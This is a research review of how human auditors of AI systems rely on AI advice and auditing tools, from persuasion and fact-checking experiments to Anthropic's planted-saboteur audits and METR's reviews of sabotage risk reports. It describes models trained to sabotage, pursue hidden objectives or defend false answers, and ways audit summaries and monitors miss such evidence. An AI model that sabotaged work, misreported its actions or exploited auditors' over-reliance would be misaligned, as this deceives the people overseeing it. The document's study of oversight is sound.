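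Each of the four conversation groups in the third experiment had roughly 50 people, so sampling error could put each percentage off by 11 to 14 points. The 46-point gap between the two advisors with feedback is much too large to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The 10-point gap without feedback could be due to chance (p = 0.35), so the results don't show that people preferred the never-right advisor. By a rough calculation, the true difference could lie anywhere from 30 points in favour of that advisor to 10 points in favour of the always-right one. The experiment does show that feedback changed how much the advisor's record mattered.

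Feedback also made people more likely to accept wrong advice from an advisor that had been right until then. After seeing the always-right advisor proved right four times, 67% of people gave up a correct answer on its word, compared with 38% of those who got no feedback. None of the registered hypotheses covered this comparison, but it makes sense, because people had learned how good the advisor usually was and that knowledge misled them on the one question where it was wrong. Switching was also reasonable, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong, while the advisor had a perfect record. An auditor who has checked many of a tool's flags and found them all correct is in a similar position when the tool makes its first mistake.

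### Reliance starts high

Most people deferred to the AI advisor from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it had proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with on the first question. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which is not a reliable increase. An exploratory comparison that allowed for how often the advisor was arguing for the correct answer found a rise from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), though the result was weaker with a different baseline.

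Drops in reliance were easier to find than increases. In the first experiment, the share of people persuaded by the half-right advisor fell from 77% on the first question to 54% on the fourth, and the share persuaded by the never-right advisor fell from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers, reliance on the advisors did not change systematically from question to question. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in these systems more than they gain it, and that they lose it only when they see evidence of error. The 67% and 38% in the third experiment suggest an exception, since a confirmed record seems to have increased reliance when people were sure of their own answer.

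Feedback did not fully correct participants' reliance on bad advice. In the first experiment, 61% of participants followed the advisor on a question they felt unsure about, even though it had just been wrong four times out of four. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same group rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. Asking auditors how much they trust a tool may therefore reveal little about how much they rely on it.

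### Noticing an error without blaming the source

Even without feedback, people were persuaded less often by false claims than by true ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the advisor persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 48% when it did not. But people who resisted the false claims did not become warier of the advisor. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Similarly, an auditor who dismisses several of a tool's flags might treat each as a one-off and trust the tool as much as before.

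People's ability to resist false claims also depended on how confident they were in their own answers. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that someone 90% sure of their answer was about 17 percentage points easier to persuade of a truth than of a falsehood. For someone 50% sure, the difference was about one point. People who turn to an AI system because they do not know the answer are therefore the least able to resist its false claims.

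Participants could rarely tell why an advisor was wrong. The researchers had instructed the never-right advisor to mislead, but after feedback participants rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Whether a system misreports its actions by mistake or on purpose can be an auditor's main finding, because the two problems need different remedies.

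### Hints and human advisors

Instead of having a conversation, half the students in the third experiment saw a single line that named an answer as correct without giving reasons. These hints changed 17% of answers, compared with 42% for conversations. With feedback, a good record also raised reliance on hints, from 6% to 25%, and there was no clear evidence that the record mattered more in conversations. Students seem to have used the record as a simple cue for whether to follow a source, while conversation made the advice more persuasive regardless of the record.

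An auditing tool that flags a transcript as suspicious gives something like a hint. A tool that drafts three paragraphs on why the behaviour was harmless is closer to the conversation, although the auditor cannot raise objections and get replies. If the result also holds for auditing, auditors who get no feedback are at more risk from drafts that argue a case than from flags alone.

In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online were paired with either GPT-5 or a fellow participant who had to argue for an assigned answer, and all received feedback. Over all five questions, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisors 65%. On the last question, an AI that had been right four times persuaded people 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right twice. The same difference in record made little difference for human advisors (51% against 45%).

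One explanation is that the human advisors often argued badly for correct answers. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the correct answer, compared with about 5% for the AI. Their poor explanations may have lost them the trust they earned by being right. People may therefore have judged both kinds of advisor by the same standard, and the AI sounded more competent.

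### Two advisors and one late score

Jones and colleagues gave feedback immediately after each piece of advice. Auditors more often get a single result that reflects many decisions and several tools. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied a small version of that problem with 26 video-game players. Each player commanded five aircraft in a naval battle and decided once a minute, for up to seven minutes, how many to send to defend their own carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. One AI advisor recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. Each player played six games that counted and saw the final score at the end of each game.

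Neither advisor gave ideal advice, and the score depended mainly on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence advisor tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attack, although the other advisor recommended attacking early. They did this much less often after a good game (p = 0.002 for the difference in pattern). Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong advisor, and so relied less on advice that had little to do with the loss.

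The data don't fully support that conclusion. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from changes in play. After every game, they asked players how much they trusted each advisor and whether it had given a completely wrong suggestion, but they did not analyse the answers. They themselves suggest that a player who holds back attackers after a defeat may just be cautious. They also had no comparison group with immediate feedback, and players could see a running score throughout, so the experiment can't show that the delay caused the mistake.

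It does illustrate a problem that prompt feedback on single answers avoids. Suppose an auditor uses one tool to search transcripts and another to grade them, and the agent turns out to leak passwords after release. If the search tool never found the relevant transcripts, the grader could not have caught the fault. An auditor who remembers disagreeing with the grader may still stop trusting it, and the search tool's weakness will then go uncorrected in the next review.

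### Abandoning an algorithm that was better

In the best-known experiments on feedback and algorithms, people saw the result of each forecast immediately and still relied on the worse source. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, people predicted business students' performance on their course from application data. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Before the main task, some participants watched a statistical model make 10 or 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Others made forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own but in one study a stranger's.

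The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. People's forecasts contained 15–29% more error for the students and 90–97% more for the states. Yet participants who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of those who had watched both forecasters, 83% had seen the model do better, and even they were less likely to choose it than participants who had not watched it. This last difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison and inconclusive in the other (p = 0.11).

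The effect could be modest. In the largest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had watched it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Many people also avoided the model without having seen it make mistakes, or kept using it after they had.

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the drop to people being less tolerant of errors from a model than from a person. In all four studies that tested this, people lost confidence in the model after seeing it make fairly small errors, but in only one did they lose confidence in a person after seeing larger errors. Participants with no experience of either forecaster also overestimated the model, expecting it to place 30 of the 50 states in exactly the right rank when it got only six right. A tool that misses one fault in five could similarly disappoint an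 auditor, even if the auditor alone would have missed half.

### When feedback corrects reliance and when it overshoots

Later work does not support the claim that people generally dislike algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour the human ones. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an analysis of 163 studies that tried to reconcile such findings. The analysis suggests that people prefer AI when they believe it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Auditors probably see their tools that way when searching thousands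 of transcripts, but less so when deciding whether a release is acceptable.

The narrower claim, that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, has mixed support. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, note that few experiments have followed Dietvorst and colleagues in having people watch an algorithm perform before deciding whether to use it. They cite two that found reliance falling faster after an algorithm's error than after a person's, and six in which people came to rely more on algorithms they saw perform well.

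The effect of feedback seems to depend on the kind of decision people make. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose one forecaster for all later forecasts before seeing any of them. In most advice experiments, including Jones and colleagues', people see the advice on each case and decide what to do with it. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2024) tested whether this difference explained why feedback had opposite effects in two branches of forecasting research. The disagreement disappeared when the researchers used the same choice format for both. This fits *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), which reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. A team that decides once whether to adopt a tool may therefore be more likely to overreact to its mistakes than an auditor who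 weighs each flag.

People also need something to compare an algorithm's errors with. In a second experiment, *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* showed participants how accurate the algorithm and human judgement each were, which could eliminate the effect of feedback. If a tool catches 80 of 100 known faults and an auditor working alone catches 50, the auditor may stop using the tool after seeing only a list of its 20 misses. Seeing both totals would show the auditor that they would catch fewer faults without it. The participants who watched both forecasters in 2015 could have made this comparison, but they had to work out the totals from 10 or 15 separate results.

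Overshooting lasts longer if people stop looking at what they reject. Gill and colleagues had participants play many rounds of rock-paper-scissors with advice from a learning algorithm. After each round, players saw the result of their choice and what the alternative would have produced. They relied on the algorithm less if it had made early errors and more if it had early successes. Players who accepted advice reacted to the result in varied ways, but those who rejected it tended to reject it again, even though they could see what it would have earned them. Auditors who dismiss a flag usually don't get that information. The players' behaviour resembles the "hot stove" effect described earlier, but missing information cannot fully explain it.

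People can regain trust in an algorithm after it fails if they keep seeing the outcomes of its advice. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people received investment advice over a series of simulated days. When the algorithm gave no explanations, adoption of its advice began at 58% and rose over the first week, until the advice failed visibly on day 7. Adoption then fell to 54%, roughly where it had started, and was back at 65% by day 10. An auditor who hears about one failure and then gets no feedback for a year doesn't see the later successes that could restore trust.

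Explanations may also be useful only with feedback. In the studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined, teams that had AI explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Teams with both explanations and feedback tended to do better than those without feedback, by about 0.6 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of zero to 0.94. Only 24 results came from studies that offered both, and those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways. People may have to see which explanations accompany wrong answers before explanations can help them. Without that feedback, a fluent explanation may mostly make advice more convincing.

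The way an algorithm is labelled can change how much people rely on it, even without feedback. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five studies with 1,167 participants in which people used an algorithm more when the researchers described it as one that learns. Such a label could help an auditor give an updated tool a second chance after early failures, but it could also encourage over-reliance if the update did not fix the weakness the auditor had found.

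### How far the results carry over to auditors

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and the tasks took minutes. Conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The researchers told participants not to look anything up and did not pay them for correct answers. Auditors can use the quick checks described earlier, such as rerunning a test. When a check settles the question, auditors are probably much harder to mislead than the 48% or 89% figures suggest, because the check gives them the feedback that participants lacked.

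The figures are more relevant to judgements that no quick check can settle, such as whether a model would behave the same way outside a test. For these, an auditor is in the same position as someone in the no-feedback condition, or a worse one, since the students' questions had definite answers that a person could in principle reach by reasoning. Nobody could run the feedback condition for a question whose answer is in dispute, so the experiments cannot show whether experience with such questions improves reliance. Jones and colleagues also compared only complete, authoritative feedback with none, so their results do not show what people learn from the partial and doubtful signals that auditors mostly get.

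Specialist knowledge might protect auditors, but the evidence is thin. In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more accurately but were no harder to talk out of their answers. A liking for effortful thinking helped slightly, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation. Only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced", so the results are weak evidence about people who test AI systems for a living.

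Expertise may also make people rely too little on AI advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people who knew more about a subject used a decision rule less and performed worse as a result. Most of the research that Gill and colleagues review finds that experience in a field lowers reliance on algorithms, or raises it up to a point and then lowers it. In their own experiment, however, people with more experience relied on algorithms more. Experienced auditors could therefore rely too little on AI output, whereas the students relied on it too much. The next section covers experiments on people auditing AI systems, which are a better guide to which mistake is more common.

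The advisors also differed from typical auditing tools. Jones and colleagues' models generated arguments for whatever answer the researchers assigned, were right always, half the time or never, and disagreed with the participant on every final question. A typical auditing tool isn't instructed to mislead, is right more often than not on easy transcripts, and usually agrees with the auditor. Its errors are rare and scattered, which makes them harder to learn from than four errors in a row.

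The setup is a closer match for an auditor who questions a system about its own conduct, because the system may defend a false account fluently and at length. Both models in the experiments are older than the systems auditors now review. GPT-5, the newer of the two, flattered people far less than GPT-4.5 (in 8% of comparable conversations against 40%), but when told to defend a wrong answer it used misleading statements more often (in 84% of conversations against 66%). When the researchers' human coders labelled the transcripts, they agreed least on misleading statements.

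## Experiments in which people check AI systems with AI help

An experiment can show whether auditors rely on AI output too much or too little only if someone knows which output was wrong. In auditing this is often hard to know, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was a failure. Some researchers therefore accept the auditors' own verdicts, while others use questions with known answers or plant a fault in a model and see who finds it.

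### Students auditing a shopping assistant

In February 2026, Park, Barreto and colleagues asked 71 students on one course at a US university to audit a chatbot that recommends products and find as many failures as they could (*Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, 2026). Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI tools and 12 minutes with them, and about half had the tools first. Most of the students had never tried to make an AI system misbehave. They chose which products to ask about and which failures to look for, such as dangerous recommendations, invented specifications or disregard for the shopper's budget.

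Without tools, a student wrote a message meant to provoke a failure, read the chatbot's reply, judged it and wrote a report. With tools, the student could get help at three points:

- A scenario generator proposed three test messages and explained what each might expose.
- A detector read the finished conversation and stated whether the chatbot had failed, in what way, where and how seriously.
- A report generator turned the conversation and the detector's findings into a draft of three or four sentences.

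Students could edit or reject anything the tools produced. A test message counted as a success if the student judged that it had made the chatbot fail.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Test messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Recorded successes | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Exchanges that students rated high or critical in severity | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
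| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The improvement was uneven. Thirty students had a higher success rate with the tools, six had a lower one, and the other 35 had no successes with or without them. Students tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack each with the tools and 2.5 without them, but as a group they had already tried every kind without help.

### Better attacks or borrowed verdicts

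No independent expert checked whether the chatbot had failed. Park and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.2, read each student's notes and final report and extract the student's conclusion. The rise from 4.0% to 14.2% could therefore mean that the students' attacks improved, that the detector led them to count ordinary answers as failures, or both. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

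The problem is worse because the tools wrote most of the text in the students' reports. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafts unchanged. When GPT-5.2 searched such a report for the student's verdict, it was reading another AI system's account of the conversation.

Comparing the messages that students wrote themselves with and without the tools does not settle which explanation is right. These messages succeeded 12.9% of the time when the tools were available, about three times the rate without them (p = 0.004). Several students said that the suggested messages had taught them how to write their own. But the detector also assessed these conversations, so the students may have become more willing to call an answer a failure.

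It is also unclear how often students agreed with the detector. The detector reported a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges (89%). In those 275, the students' category of failure matched the detector's 96% of the time, and their severity rating matched 81% of the time. These rates suggest almost complete deference, but only 51 exchanges counted as successes, so at least 224 of the flagged ones did not end with a recorded verdict that the chatbot had failed.

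The paper's definitions explain part of the gap. A flag marks a possible failure, which the student may confirm or dismiss, whereas an exchange counts as a success only if the student concludes that the chatbot failed. Students may have used the category to record what they were testing for, and the severity rating to record how bad such a failure would be. At least 82 of the 133 exchanges that students rated high or critical were not successes, which fits this reading. The same was true of at least 24 of the 35 rated that way without tools.

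But Park and colleagues do not say that students used the labels this way, or explain why students who disagreed with the detector would submit unedited drafts based on its findings. They also told GPT-5.2 to count ambiguous notes as successes, which makes the low total even more puzzling.

If the labels show what students believed, the students accepted nearly everything the detector reported, but if the successes show it, they rejected at least four flags in five. Students could revise the labels along with the draft, so a match may mean only that they left the labels unchanged. The 96% is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance, and without independent verdicts nobody can tell how many flags deserved rejection.

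The unedited reports are better evidence that students left work to the tools. One student said they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it" when auditing with AI. But this was a short classroom exercise with nothing at stake, and an auditor whose name goes on a risk report has more reason to edit. The tools and the chatbot also both ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so they may have shared blind spots.

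### Proposing tests and delivering verdicts

When an AI suggests a test message, the auditor still does most of the work. The auditor sends the message and can see from the reply whether it provoked anything interesting, so a poor suggestion wastes only a minute. When the AI gives a verdict instead, it has already done the thinking, and if the auditor accepts a wrong verdict, the error goes into the report.

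Proposals can still narrow an auditor's search. In Park and colleagues' survey, 24 students said that the scenario generator helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined, but six described being drawn towards its style. After using a few of the tool's messages, one began writing similar ones. A generator can widen each auditor's search while making different auditors' searches more alike, so a whole team might miss the same fault. Park and colleagues did not follow students for long enough to test this.

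They also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems at or with an e-commerce platform. One worried that generated messages "converge upon averages". The four wanted to know how current the tool's attacks were, and one asked whether she could replay a successful attack after the developer had fixed the chatbot. A replay would give auditors quick feedback on whether the fix worked.

Because students had all three tools or none, the study cannot show which tool caused which effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gives clearer evidence on verdicts. In this study, people labelled texts on subjective questions, with or without suggestions from a language model. When people saw the suggestions, the overlap between the group's labels and the model's rose by 40% or more. All five people labelling a text were also more likely to agree when the interface had already filled in the suggestions.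 A manager might take agreement among five auditors as strong confirmation even though all five had started from the same AI verdict.

### What fact-checkers should see

Google DeepMind has tested different kinds of help separately, on questions with known answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online judged whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, had given to real users. Three specially trained raters had checked each sentence beforehand, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

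The help came from an AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave an overall judgement. Its output came in distinct parts, so Jain and colleagues could show different parts to different groups of raters. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using ten separate groups of about 72 people each.

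The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least certain. Its accuracy on them was 60.5%, compared with 67.3% for people working without help. Despite being less accurate, the fact-checker could still have helped its users by finding a web page that they would have missed.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
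| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotations and reasoning | Higher | No clear change |
| Judgement alone | Higher | No clear change |
| Judgement and confidence score | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and judgement | 86% | Lower (about 45%) |
| Quotations, reasoning, judgement and confidence score | 84% | Lower |
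| Debate: two full analyses with opposite conclusions | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% is a calculation from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and judgement together did very well when the fact-checker was right and very badly when it was wrong. These gains and losses largely cancelled out, so their overall accuracy was not reliably better than that of people with no help. A developer who tested an auditing tool only by measuring auditors' overall accuracy could therefore find no difference, even if auditors had abandoned many true findings on the tool's advice.

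Search results and quotations collected by the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 73.3% (p = 0.023) without pushing raters towards its conclusion. An auditing tool could similarly show the steps in a transcript where an agent deleted files or used a password, and leave the auditor to decide what they meant.

Jain and colleagues conclude that this was the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the fact-checker was right without reducing it when it was wrong, but the data are less clear-cut. A judgement alone, and quotations with reasoning, also improved accuracy when the fact-checker was right, and the drops in accuracy when it was wrong were not statistically significant. Jain and colleagues also describe no correction for comparing nine kinds of help with no help. Even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result as strong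 as p = 0.023.

Raters who saw a debate, in the form of two opposing analyses, were right 64.9% of the time, which was not reliably different from having no help. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it. The fact-checker had also not been trained to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

Neither warnings nor money prevented over-reliance. The screen warned raters that the AI's analysis could be misleading and its verdicts wrong. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. With this bonus on offer, people working alone were more accurate on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4% without it). But those who saw the quotations, reasoning and judgement were still much less accurate on such sentences than people without help (p < 0.001). An instruction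 in an auditor's manual to "treat AI output with caution" may also do little to prevent over-reliance.

### Giving people only the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues also tested a way of dividing the work between people and the fact-checker. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted results, and measured how often the rest agreed. If agreement was 62% or lower, people judged the sentence and their majority verdict was used. Otherwise, the fact-checker's judgement was used.

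| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| Fact-checker alone | 87.7% |
| Fact-checker, with people judging the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing search results and quotations | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, people's majority verdicts were right 71.3% of the time and the AI fact-checker's 60.5%. This difference of about 30 sentences, or 1.6% of the whole set, accounts for the rise in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The combination worked because the fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell less than the fact-checker's on difficult sentences.

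This method misses errors in the sentences that nobody checks. The fact-checker got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that people judged. The other 125 or so, more than half, were in sentences where its confidence was higher. An auditing tool may also clear a dangerous transcript with high confidence because it has no category for the danger. Auditors who read only the uncertain cases would not see that transcript, which is another reason to read some cleared transcripts at random.

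Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so it may work less well on new material. A developer copying the method would need one set of transcripts with known answers to choose a cut-off and a separate set to test it, and neither set exists for a fault that has never appeared before.

The benefit of search results and quotations was also temporary. The group that reached 91.3% could include people from earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of its advantage. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individuals working without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Search results and quotations no longer clearly improved accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's full output with its confidence score reduced it from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

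Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, including practice on other teams' fact-checking tasks. They describe no feedback on individual ratings during the work. If practice is the explanation, people got better at checking without being told which of their answers were wrong, perhaps because looking up a fact often settles the question. Another possible explanation is that weaker raters dropped out. In either case, a test of an auditing tool on newly hired staff may be a poor predictor of its effect on the same staff a year later.

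### A tool that over-reports something rare

Faults in AI systems are often rare, and a tool for finding them may report far too many. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 members of the public use AI tools to diagnose fictitious patients, each of whom had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. Von Felten and colleagues classified reliance using Schemmer and colleagues' scheme.

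Participants used two versions of the tool. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained on cases that were about 90% dengue, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. Participants judged 60 patients with each version. For each patient, they gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then decided whether to change their own. The researchers selected the cases so that both versions were right exactly half the time, so any difference in reliance came from the pattern of the errors rather than their number.

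| | Balanced tool | Tool that over-reported dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after a wrong first diagnosis (relative AI reliance) | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first diagnosis despite wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 58% | 75% |

People seem to have noticed that one tool kept suggesting a rare disease, and they stopped following its advice. They avoided many of its errors this way but also rejected nearly all its correct advice. They did not become better at telling good advice from bad. On average, when they had the right diagnosis and received wrong advice, they abandoned their diagnosis 25% of the time, about twice as often as they accepted a correction they needed.

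The tool still influenced participants, who were more likely to diagnose dengue after seeing its advice than after seeing the balanced tool's. As the session went on, they also became more likely to diagnose dengue before seeing the tool's advice on a patient. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the tool's bias gradually becoming the user's own. However, some of the extra dengue diagnoses may have been right, because the set of patients shown with the skewed tool contained more dengue cases. The researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plans.

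Developers who build a detector for a rare fault face a similar problem. Ordinary transcripts contain too few examples to train on, so developers may use a collection in which the fault is common. The detector will then tend to report the fault too often. If auditors react as these participants did, most will learn to dismiss its flags. At the rate in the experiment, an auditor would accept only 12 of every 100 correct flags for faults they would otherwise have missed. Meanwhile, the auditor could gradually come to think the fault is more common.

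Park and colleagues' results may show the same combination. If the recorded successes reflect the students' real verdicts, the students dismissed most flags from a detector that one of them said "wanted to over report". Yet the share of exchanges they rated high or critical in severity was three times as large with the tools as without them. This is only one reading of unclear data, and the two experiments differ in many ways.

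Von Felten and colleagues' experiment is also an imperfect model of auditing. An auditing tool that checks mostly harmless transcripts is right far more than half the time, even if most of its flags are wrong. Its users see long runs of correct "no fault" results, which could lead them to trust those results while distrusting its flags. Participants in the experiment never saw such runs, so it cannot show whether auditors would rely too much on a tool when it raises no flag.

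### Searching for a planted fault

Researchers can know the right answer to a whole audit in advance if they build the fault themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams could question the model and study its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. They used a mix of training data searches, tests of the model's behaviour and interpretability tools, which help people work out what a model's internal activity represents. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective.

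Only one team had restricted access, so its failure could be due to its members as much as to the restriction. Still, the successful teams could check the model's answers against material it had not produced for them. An outside evaluator with only a chat window and a few weeks cannot do this.

A person can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. That makes it hard to collect enough results to compare methods, and skilled auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaces the human auditor with AI agents, which can repeat the same game many times. A single agent found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were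 again essential.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with test models and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. It did so by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read. The researchers developed the hidden-objective agent on the same game they used to test it, so it may do worse on unfamiliar models. *AuditBench* (2026) has since provided a set of 56 models, covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, for comparing such agents.

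Unlike the studies above, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual arrangement in pre-deployment review, where a human auditor works from an AI agent's output. The researchers used five versions of an internal Anthropic model. They had trained three to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and had given the other two no such training. An AI auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, scored them and wrote a report on each model. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

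Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the result comes from one auditor and five models, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors in general would succeed.

The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence of the other two in individual conversations, and its summaries and scores for those conversations were almost always right. But this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of results, because all five models behaved oddly often enough to obscure it. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour, and one of the most useful scores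 was for merely bizarre behaviour.

Bowman therefore relied heavily on the agent to choose what he read, but he interpreted the material himself. If he had accepted the overall report, he would have passed two saboteurs. A senior manager who reads only a summary of a risk report is in a worse position than Bowman, because the manager can't tell from the summary that evidence is missing.

The test was also easier than some real audits would be, because the saboteurs sometimes stated their intentions in writing and misbehaved in some settings where the researchers had not intended them to. It was harder in one respect, because the two sound models behaved worse than the models Anthropic releases. If the sound models had behaved as well as a released model, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. An auditor who uses average scores therefore needs a sound model of similar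 general quality for comparison.

Auditors who read the transcripts can still miss faults, particularly subtle ones. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that auditors with AI help distinguished faulty from honest research little better than chance. In a random pair of one faulty and one honest transcript, the faulty one had the higher risk rating about 59% of the time.

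Better displays may not make people more accurate at checking AI work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With a standard display, which listed the agent's steps alongside summaries, people missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An auditor who became more confident without becoming more accurate would be less well calibrated.

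## What published safety reviews relied on and what they discounted

Treutlein and colleagues could tell whether Bowman's verdicts were right because they had built the saboteur models themselves. Nobody can check a real review this way, but a published review can still show which evidence persuaded the auditors, which evidence they discounted, and how confident they were in their conclusions. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are especially useful because METR describes what it received and explains its doubts.

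A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and a review by METR, as practice for possible obligations under its own safety policy. By November 2026 METR had published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

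### Reviews that mostly came after release

| METR's review | Models covered | Evidence beyond the public report | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both already released | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one structured staff interview | Agreed that sabotage risk was very low |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6, public for weeks | Redacted passages, draft internal review, answers to questions | Agreed that risk was very low but not negligible |
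| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 and less capable models, after release | Non-public materials, some from an earlier review | Agreed that risk was very low, but called the evidence inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Mythos 5, open to selected organisations, and the unreleased "Model 2" | Internal version of the risk report only | Best guess that risk was low |
| 5 November 2026 | Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agreed that risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed an early-warning threshold |

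None of the five reviews was a pre-deployment review of a public release. The last two came closest because they covered Model 2, but Anthropic's staff were already using it. METR also lists pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, among other models, and found no confirmed sabotage. In the five reviews, unlike in these evaluations, METR had to judge a developer's whole argument.

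METR wrote both reviews after release, so it had evidence that a pre-release auditor would not have. In March, it wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without major incidents. In May, it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

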